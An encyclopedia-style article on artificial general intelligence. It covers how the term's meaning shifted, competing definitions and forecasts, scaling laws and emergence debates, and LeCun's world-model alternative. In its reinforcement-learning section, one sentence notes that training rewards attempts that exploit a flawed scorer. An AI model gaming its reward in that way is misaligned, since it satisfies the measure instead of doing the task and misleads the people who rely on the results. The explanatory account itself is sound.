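# Artificial general intelligence in the 2020s: competing hypotheses about its arrival and the years before it

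## What "artificial general intelligence" has meant

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely defined threshold at which artificial intelligence matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does only one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising speech. Several of the largest AI companies name AGI as their goal, and researchers, forecasters and company heads have published many claims about what will produce it, when it will arrive, and what the years before it will look like. Some of them see the 2020s as the last years before AGI, some as its first years, and some as an ordinary period of technical change. Their disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of the term itself, whose meaning has shifted several times since 1997.

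### From thinking machines to narrow AI

The idea of artificial general intelligence predates the term. In 1947 the British mathematician Alan Turing said that a computing machine could do any job of a "human computer", then a person who did calculations by hand, in one ten-thousandth of the time. A newsletter history of the term, jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, treats this as the first proposal of a machine with general abilities, though Turing's claim was narrower than it now sounds. His 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" described a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if judges take it for the person often enough. The test judges the machine only by its performance, regardless of its internal workings, and uses humans as the standard. Most later definitions do the same.

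The researchers who founded the field in the 1950s expected quick success. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. These forecasts covered a wider range of abilities than most current ones, including manual work and social life.

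Simon's deadline passed in 1985 with no such machine close to being built. Funding agencies had already lost patience in the early 1970s and pressed researchers for useful applications. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which apply hand-written rules, and for Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan whose aims included casual conversation with a computer. That funding collapsed by the end of the decade. In the 1990s most researchers turned to separate problems with checkable results, and many avoided talk of human-level machines. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people in that period took anyone who spoke of building real thinking machines for "a nutcase".

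### The name and the formal theory

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in such work. Gubrud thought military production during the Cold War had been limited by people's tendency to tire, make mistakes and resist orders, and that a general substitute for people would remove this limit. He also doubted that machines would stay at the human level for long.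 Even a machine that only equalled a person could work without rest, and its owners could copy it without twenty years of schooling, so he thought a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it.

Three years later the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical theory of an ideal general agent. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, and it chooses an action. It does not know what kind of world it is in. It therefore considers every world that a computer program could generate and that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter and Shane Legg later described intelligence, in words that jasmi.news quotes, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned the description into a measure:

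Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A chess program, which earns a high reward in one environment and almost none elsewhere, scores lower than an agent with middling results in very many environments. Nobody can compute a real system's exact score, because no general procedure finds K. The formula defines generality without mentioning people or jobs, and makes it a matter of degree with no special point at the human level.

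The term came into wide use by another route. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on approaches to broadly capable AI. "Real AI" seemed too provocative, so he asked friends for ideas. Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel said in a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that the phrase lacked "a certain pizazz" but was the best option available. He learned only later that Gubrud had already used it. He had rejected "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to people building existing systems, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also conceded that no real system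 is totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

A small research community formed around the book and has held a yearly conference since 2008. Its aim, in Goertzel's loose definition, was a system with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve kinds unknown when it was created. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, calls the term an attempt to get back to the field's original goal after projects such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who also worked in AI at the time, took the term as a slight because it implied that everyone outside the group was doing lesser work, though some of that narrow work later helped advance the whole field.

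### From a research aim to an economic threshold

Goertzel's definition gave researchers a goal but gave outsiders no way to tell when it had been reached. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a more practical measure, an "employment test" that counts the fraction of ordinary human jobs machines can do acceptably. Meanwhile, definitions stopped including the physical half of Simon's forecast. Computers were good at many things people find hard, such as long calculations, but bad at folding laundry or turning doorknobs, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Mitchell told Scientific American that as robots kept struggling with objects, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

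OpenAI's 2018 Charter established the economic reading of AGI by defining it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording drops self-understanding and any explicit requirement that the system learn new kinds of task, and the tasks that matter are those with market value. According to press reports relayed by jasmi.news, OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft defined AGI more bluntly, as systems able to generate $100 billion in profits. The economic reading was less new than the line from Goertzel to OpenAI suggests, because Gubrud's forgotten definition was also based on the replacement of human labour.

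One explanation for the drift is that companies need a goal they can measure and sell. A more critical one is that they have lowered the standard to match their products. The term now mixes two properties that Musser separates, the breadth of a system's abilities and their level. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models could barely stay coherent, yet people could ask them about almost anything. A writer who requires only breadth can say that AGI arrived years ago, while one who requires superhuman ability can say that it has not arrived.

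### Four definitions and one imagined system

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in current use. The RAND researchers disclose that language models drafted most of the prose, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. The report synthesises other people's work, contains no new measurements, and is useful here mainly as an overview.

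Four of the eight definitions matter most for comparing forecasts. The first is OpenAI's. The second is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in surveys of AI researchers. The third, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, compares AI with an educated adult, ability by ability. The fourth is "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky, then head of the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced in 2016 because he cared about the size of AI's effect and wanted to leave open what kind of system would cause it.

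| Definition | What a system must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Outperform people, with high autonomy, at most work of economic value | Which tasks count, and what "most" means |
| HLMI (surveys) | Older wording: do most professions at least as well as a typical person. Newer wording: do every task better and more cheaply than people | Whether anyone puts the machines to work |
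| Cognitive equivalence (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, among them reasoning, memory and perception | Whether the system is of any economic use |
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | Bring about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Which abilities it has; it may lack many human ones |

The two wordings of HLMI differ greatly, and Sarma and colleagues use both under that name, so a survey result means little unless the reader knows how the question was worded. Their other four definitions are more specialised: systems that beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, that set and pursue their own complex goals, that automate AI research, or that do original science.

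Suppose that in 2030 a company completes a system that does any task a person can do at a computer, better than a typical professional and for less money. It cannot lift, cook or drive, and it retains nothing from one assignment to the next except the files someone gives it. For now, the company keeps it in its own laboratory.

This system is AGI by OpenAI's definition if one weighs work by the wages paid in a rich country and desk work makes up more than half of the total, but not if one counts the world's workers, since a great many of them farm, build, clean or nurse. It probably falls short of the older wording of HLMI, because so many professions have a manual part. It certainly falls short of the newer wording, because being unable to do even one task, such as laying bricks, is enough to disqualify it. For cognitive equivalence, its lack of hands hardly matters, but its lack of lasting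 memory does, since memory is among the ten areas. It is not transformative AI in 2030, because nobody outside the company has used it, though it could become transformative by 2045 without any change to its code.

### Capability, deployment and social change

That last case shows why a date for AGI needs a stage as well as a definition. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists when the first system has it, probably inside the company that built the system, where outsiders may find it hard to verify. Deployment follows when firms build the capability into widely used products and workflows. Social transformation begins when the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or the balance between states.

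Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right. For example, a system built in 2030 might go on sale in 2032. Hospitals, courts and banks might then spend the next decade changing their rules, retraining staff and settling who is liable for the system's mistakes, so that the effect reaches employment figures only in 2045.

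The two forecasts are compatible only if a fifteen-year gap is plausible. History offers some support, since productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But software spreads faster than electrical machinery did. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in 2022. A sufficiently capable system might also shorten the gap by rewriting a firm's old software or training its staff to use the system, and someone who expects this cannot accept both forecasts.

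The distinction matters for policy. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A government worried about dangerous abilities, such as hacking, has to watch the first stage, because those abilities can do harm long before wide deployment, while one worried about employment can focus on the later stages.

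### How present systems work

Most current claims about AGI concern systems built around large language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its basic training consists of predicting text. A program splits a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the network the start of a passage. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then computes the error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. The error is about 1.39 for a probability of one in four and about 0.69 for one in two. The program uses the error to work out which direction to nudge each parameter so that the correct token would have been a little more likely, then makes those changes. It repeats this process over trillions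 of tokens.

Although the task is narrow, a model needs more than grammar to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook or the last line of a detective story, and Musser notes that this training forces it to absorb considerable knowledge of the world. The trained model writes the same way, by predicting one token, adding it to the text, and predicting the next.

A model trained only to predict text imitates its sources, including their errors. Reinforcement learning then trains it on scored attempts. The model tries a task several times, and a scorer rates each attempt. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. Training then makes the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely and those behind low-scoring ones less likely. A model can learn methods this way that no one wrote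 down for it to copy, including reasoning at length before answering. The method depends on the scorer, which gives a clear signal where success is easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, but a much weaker one for good judgment or taste. If the scorer has a flaw, training rewards attempts that exploit it.

An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The software around the model, called its harness, gives it a goal and a list of possible actions, such as searching the web, opening a file or running a command. The model writes out an action, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then chooses the next action. An agent asked to repair a faulty program might read the code, run the tests, edit a line and run the tests again, continuing for minutes or hours. The model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed during this work, so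 what the agent finds out is kept only in its notes and current text. This is why the imagined system above could do a professional's work and still start each assignment from nothing.

### Three questions that divide the forecasts

Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute over when AGI will arrive. People with similar training who look at the same data still predict different dates, and Sarma and colleagues trace this to three questions.

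The first question is whether present methods are enough. That depends on whether more computing power and data will keep improving the models, and whether that improvement leads to general intelligence at all. Optimists point to how regular the gains have been and how many subjects one model now covers. Doubters hold that some ingredient is missing, perhaps a model of how the physical world behaves, and the most pessimistic add that present systems could not invent it themselves. Higher test scores will not settle the question, because both camps expect them. Reliable performance on kinds of problems that are truly new to the models would be much stronger evidence.

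People also disagree about how fast AI will improve once it helps to build AI. One view is that if models take over most of the research, each generation might speed up the next until years of progress fit into months. Others expect the same feedback to work gradually and visibly, with AI helping a little at first and much more later. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to keep progress slow even after machines do all the research. The share of AI research done by machines is the obvious measure to watch, but the companies have the best figures, and the measure is easy to misread. If each advance is harder to find than the last, more automation may only keep progress at its old pace.

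The remaining question is how fast AI use will spread through the economy. Regulation, liability, old habits and the need for physical equipment slow the adoption of new technologies, while competition between firms and states speeds it up. Evidence from today's products may never settle the question, because those who expect rapid spread have in mind systems far more capable than any now on sale.

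The answers vary independently. Someone can expect very fast progress inside laboratories and slow change everywhere else, a combination some people find the most worrying because outsiders would see little of the progress. Sarma and colleagues match typical sets of answers to dates. People who think present methods suffice and expect AI to speed up research tend to name the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think the methods need specific additions name the mid-2030s to the 2040s. Those who think deep learning, the training of large neural networks, will hit fundamental limits name the 2050s or later. People who doubt that AI will spread quickly through the economy may accept any of these dates for the technology and still expect the transformation in the 2040s or beyond.

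### What "pre-AGI period" takes for granted

The phrase "pre-AGI period" assumes that there is a threshold, that AI has not yet crossed it but will, and that the crossing will matter enough to divide history into a before and an after. Those who say that AGI has arrived deny that the crossing still lies ahead. None of these assumptions follows from progress in AI alone. On Hutter and Legg's measure, generality rises by degrees, and Goertzel himself told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Gubrud expected machines to take unfamiliar forms and to bypass human equivalence. If he was right, there may be no year in which AI equals people, only a long period in which it is far ahead of them at some tasks and behind at others.

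The phrase is easiest to defend when it refers to a specific threshold that would change what happens next, such as AI becoming able to do AI research without people. The years before that point would be a distinct period even if nobody could date its end until later. Without such a threshold, the phrase has no fixed meaning. The imagined system of 2030 would end the pre-AGI period on one reading of OpenAI's definition but not on most of the others.

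## The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that general intelligence will emerge from simple neural networks trained with enough computing power on enough varied data. Its proponents think present methods suffice for AGI and that the remaining obstacles are money, chips and engineering. A few researchers had believed something like it for decades. It became prominent in 2020, when OpenAI published measurements of how language models improve with size and, four months later, introduced a model large enough to test whether the improvement continued.

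### The power law

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Most were transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. For each network they recorded the loss, or average prediction error per token. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the model's size, data or compute, as long as the other two were not in short supply. The network's shape had little effect, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

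For compute, their fitted formula is

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute (used as efficiently as possible), and C_c is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens. Because the loss depends on a power of compute, multiplying compute by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 2.0 would fall to 1.78, so the probability the model typically gives to the correct token would rise from about 13.5% to 16.8%. A hundred times the compute cuts the loss by about 21%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million (2^20) times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was flattening, though they noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

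*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., May 2020) extended the test with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The loss stayed close to the power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3 could also learn a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The score with one example matched the best system that another team had trained specially for such questions, and the score with several beat it. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, other researchers had taken the small gain from a recent doubling of model size as evidence that larger models were "not the path forward". GPT-3 beat the previous record by 8 points without examples and by 18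 with them. It still did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

### How large a model, and how much text

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and for two years models grew while their training data stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

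Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this balance between model size and training data was wrong. They trained over 400 models and estimated the best balance by following models of fixed size through training runs of different lengths, comparing models of different sizes that used equal compute, and fitting a formula to all the final losses. All three methods indicated that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each.

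Hoffmann and colleagues traced their disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best when the decline ends as the data runs out. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than a run planned to end at that point would have reached. They had also relied mostly on much smaller models, and the trend curves slightly at larger sizes.

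As a check, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model from their company, DeepMind. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. It also needed less compute to run.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
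|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The best ratio is not always 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites later work in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data.

Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the form of the law:

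L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. E stays fixed because it represents the unpredictability of the text itself, such as which name a novelist will choose for a character. The 11% rule can therefore hold only while the loss is well above E. Closer to E, ten times the compute still removes a steady share of the loss above E, but the total loss hardly falls.

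### Branwen's argument

These laws describe prediction error, so drawing a conclusion about AGI from them requires a further argument. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave the best-known version in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The essay is long and polemical, but its argument can be reduced to five premises.

1. The loss will keep falling along the power law as developers enlarge networks of designs that already exist.
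2. Human writing reflects its authors' grasp of logic, causes, physical objects and other people, so perfect prediction of it requires the same grasp.
3. A network learns the easy regularities first, so the errors that remain late in training come increasingly from passages that call for reasoning.
4. With enough varied data, a general rule takes up less of the network than memorised cases do, so training will find the rule.
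5. The compute this takes is within the reach of large companies and governments.

If all five are true, scale alone leads to general intelligence. Branwen supports the third premise with rough figures for a model that predicts text one character at a time. Blind guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers that to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense, and people achieve about 0.7. The late gains are tiny but important, which Branwen summarizes as "the last bits are deepest". If a model cannot predict whether "Janelle" is "he" or "she", its loss is less than 0.02 bits per character higher than that of a model that always gets it right, though any human reader would notice the mistake.

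Arithmetic illustrates the fourth premise. A small network can store a table of the sums it has seen, and at first this is the easiest way to predict them. But the web contains far too many different sums to store in a table, so a procedure for adding eventually becomes the more compact solution.

Branwen admitted that he had long found this reasoning too much like a magic trick. Many procedures, such as AIXI, produce intelligence in theory but need computers that can't be built. Prediction might have needed more text than exists, or a different kind of network. GPT-3 persuaded him because it cost only about $5 million to train and its abilities had grown with its size.

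Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second comes from a formula that appears to use natural logarithms, as Kaplan and colleagues do. In those units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by roughly a quarter. He calculated that a successor with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reach about 1.24, a further cut of 28%, which is slightly more than GPT-3's.

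The argument implied that nobody had to wait for a missing invention. Branwen thought models with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million to train, and that the scarcest resource was conviction. He contrasted OpenAI with DeepMind, which he said held a "weak" scaling hypothesis, in which each part of a mind improves with scale but researchers still have to invent the parts one by one. If OpenAI was right, the years before AGI would consist of ever larger training runs, which would produce new abilities that no one had designed. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, he correctly expected the race for more parameters to stall after Chinchilla. He also expected the large companies to keep their models from the public for fear of bad press. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, since ChatGPT's success pushed them all to release their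 models.

### Does a lower loss bring general ability?

The loss is an average over all tokens, most of them easy, and it does not show what a model will be able to do. Branwen conceded that he did not know which abilities the next large drop in loss would bring and knew of nobody who did.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to arrive suddenly. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of short sums, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until performance jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion, so the threshold depends on the model as well as the task.

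Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a strong example of greater scale being enough where experts had suspected a missing ingredient. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, suspected that the cause was its left-to-right design and proposed a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same left-to-right design and about eight times GPT-3's compute. This is only one case, however, and PaLM still failed dozens of other tasks.

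Emergence supports the scaling hypothesis because it suggests that larger models will gain abilities that smaller ones lack. But if those abilities cannot be predicted from smaller models, researchers cannot use a smooth loss curve to predict when AGI will arrive.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses this explanation as the "mirage" hypothesis. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the score rises from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%, which makes a gradual improvement in skill seem like a jump. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), finer measures turned some of the reported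 jumps into smooth curves.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, the probability that small models gave to the right answer was already improving while their scores stayed near chance. But they also found jumps on multiple-choice questions, where there is no long answer to get right token by token. Such questions are still scored as all-or-nothing, so Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored two exams with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. Both stayed flat until the model's training loss fell below a certain level and then improved, just as accuracy did. A different kind of jump appears within single training runs. *A Review of Developmental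 Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became better, on a continuous measure, at using its input as a guide after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

Schaeffer's explanation therefore accounts for some of the jumps but probably not all. Du and colleagues propose defining an emergent ability by the loss at which it appears, which makes loss a better guide to ability than parameter count. But no one knows where a threshold lies until a model has been seen to cross it, so a developer can forecast the next model's loss fairly well and still be surprised by what it can do.

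Neither side of this dispute establishes that the abilities add up to general intelligence. A model could acquire many separate skills, each at its own threshold, without becoming generally intelligent. The LessWrong forum essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted roughly this outcome, in which bigger models would produce more text that resembles abstract reasoning but stay weak at it relative to their other abilities.

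### The limit on human text

Chinchilla made data a much more serious constraint. A developer with 10,000 times the compute needs only about 12 times as much text by Kaplan and colleagues' figures, but about 100 times as much by Hoffmann and colleagues'. Starting from Chinchilla's training set, that is 140 trillion tokens. The filtered web crawl that supplied most of GPT-3's training text contained 410 billion. People write more every year, but the increase is too slow to match such growth in compute, and much of what they write is of little use for training.

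Developers have several ways around the data shortage. They can filter text more carefully, since a model needs fewer tokens when the text is better. They can reuse the best sources, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia more than three times over, although each repetition helps less. They can add images, audio and video. They can also have models produce the data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, suggests that this could overcome the shortage "relatively smoothly", with models learning from their own actions in simulations and in the real world.

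How well a model's own text can replace human text in training depends on the task. A model that trains on its own unchecked text can learn its own mistakes. If a program tests each attempt and keeps the successes, the saved text adds information the model lacked about which attempts work. Such programs exist for proofs but not for legal judgment or good prose, so human text is hardest to replace in those two areas.

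### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Late in 2024 the main source of progress began to change. OpenAI's o1 and the "reasoning models" that followed it were still trained first to predict text, but their developers then used much more compute for reinforcement learning and let the models reason at length before answering. Developers could now make models more capable by using more compute for text prediction, for reinforcement learning or for running the finished model.

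Extra compute at run time can help a great deal. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a checker can recognise a correct solution. At least one of ten attempts then succeeds 89% of the time, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or 11%. Without a checker, the model has to choose among its own answers, and much of this gain disappears. Longer reasoning helps in a different way, by letting a model break a problem into steps, use earlier results and catch errors.

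Both methods depend on the earlier kind of scaling. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from it. Wei and colleagues found that asking models to write out intermediate steps helped with mathematical word problems only in models trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP. Large-scale text prediction seems to have produced the ability that the later methods strengthened.

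Progress has not slowed since the change. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates each test's difficulty together with each model's ability, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. In Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8 and o1 (December 2024) scores 142.3. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scores it at 167. The best score thus rose by about 16 points in the 21 months before o1 and by about 25 in the 21 months after it.

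That is strong evidence against a general halt in progress, but weaker evidence about the cause. Epoch dates the acceleration to about April 2024, some months before o1, so reasoning models may not explain all of it. The index also cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues say the gains in algorithmic efficiency came mostly from many small improvements, which fits Branwen's view that engineering can drive progress without a decisive invention. They add that scaling laws have predicted ability well over limited ranges and that simple versions sometimes fail.

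### Confirmed or amended?

Whether the scaling hypothesis was right depends on which claim is meant. The narrow claim in Branwen's essay, which he calls the pretraining thesis, is that a model that predicts text well enough must understand what people understand. Developers changed course long before anyone had fully tested this, so the thesis is unproven rather than refuted. But it was an incomplete description of how the most capable systems came about. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had expected this, writing in the GPT-3 paper that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" (self-supervised prediction is training on raw text without human labels). They named reinforcement learning, human feedback and images as likely additions.

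The broader claim, that simple and general learning methods become intelligent at sufficient scale, has held up better. Reinforcement learning, an old and general method, also improved with compute. In his 2020 essay, Branwen imagined a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3, trained on several kinds of data, at the core of an agent that learns by planning and reward. In October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes".

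The broader claim has survived partly because it has become looser. In 2020 it came with a formula for the loss curve, and a bend in that curve would have counted against it. If any successful addition now counts as engineering, hardly any result could count against the claim. Reinforcement learning also changes which abilities improve with scale. Text prediction trains a model on everything people write about, whereas reinforcement learning helps most where someone can score the result. Fast progress in mathematics and programming is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than equal progress across all subjects would be.

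A fairer test of the scaling hypothesis is whether more compute and familiar methods can close the remaining gaps, or whether closing them requires a new way of learning. One such gap is continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after release. Branwen predicted in 2022 that it would emerge once developers trained large models on a continuing stream of data. In a 2025 note, he wrote that research still supported this but that developers were not yet using it. Critics who think current systems lack an essential ingredient often point to the same gap.

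## The view that current systems lack something essential

The main rival to the scaling hypothesis is the view that AI will not reach the human level until someone invents an ingredient that current systems lack. Its supporters accept that larger models and longer training make better products, but they expect the gains to stop short of general intelligence. The 2020s would then be a productive decade for AI without leading up to AGI, since nobody can predict when the missing ingredient will be invented. Supporters disagree about what it is, and their candidates include a model of the physical world, symbolic reasoning, the ability to learn new skills quickly, learning from experience, and lasting memory.

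The view was widespread among researchers in early 2025. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed the field for its report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The sample was self-selected and leaned towards academics (67%), and 53% of responses came from North America. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague, so a respondent who expected AGI from today's methods plus one modest addition could have answered "unlikely".

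### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, published the most detailed alternative in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, starts from three problems, listed in yschoe (2022), in *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*: how machines can learn about the world largely by observation, how they can reason and plan with methods that suit neural networks, and how they can represent events and plans at several levels of detail. Observation matters because trial and error in the real world is expensive and dangerous, according to JEPA Wiki's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The paper is a blueprint and reports no experiments. LeCun compared it to setting out the principles of rocketry without the details of how to build a rocket,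 in an interview published as ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*.

The proposed system chooses its actions by imagining their results:

1. A perception module turns sensor readings into an abstract description of the present state.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
4. A cost module gives every predicted state a number, low for good states and high for bad ones, and adds the numbers up.
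5. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until it finds no better plan.
6. The system carries out the first action, observes what happened and plans again.

The cost module has a fixed part, which plays the role of pain or hunger, and a trainable part, the critic, which learns to estimate future costs. A short-term memory stores states, and the configurator adjusts the other modules for each task. This planning is slow, so the system can also train a faster network to imitate the plans, much as a practised driver steers without thinking about each turn.

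The world model is the hard part, and LeCun's proposal for it is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose the system watches a video of a car approaching a fork in the road. A model that predicts the next frames pixel by pixel must guess how every leaf on every tree will move, which is impossible and useless. A JEPA first encodes the present scene x and the later scene y as abstract descriptions s_x and s_y, and it learns to predict one description from the other. Its error is

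E = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D measures the distance between the actual and predicted descriptions. The extra variable z stands for whatever s_x does not settle, such as whether the car turns left or right. Encoders can leave the leaves out altogether. But they could also reduce the error to zero by giving every scene the same description, so training needs a second term that forces the descriptions to carry information. Stacked JEPAs would predict in fine detail over short periods and in outline over long ones, so that a plan to travel to another city need not specify each footstep.

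LeCun argues that next-word prediction cannot do the same job, for several reasons. One is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In later talks he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 10^15 bytes through two million optic nerve fibres, about 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. But successive moments of vision are highly repetitive, and people born blind are no less intelligent, which weakens the comparison.

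He also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.001, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and under 1% for 5,000. The formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake, but reasoning models often recover by checking and revising their own work. Finally, he objected that a language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token and does not search among possible futures before acting. Reasoning models weaken this objection too, since they can write out several plans and compare them, though they do this in words.

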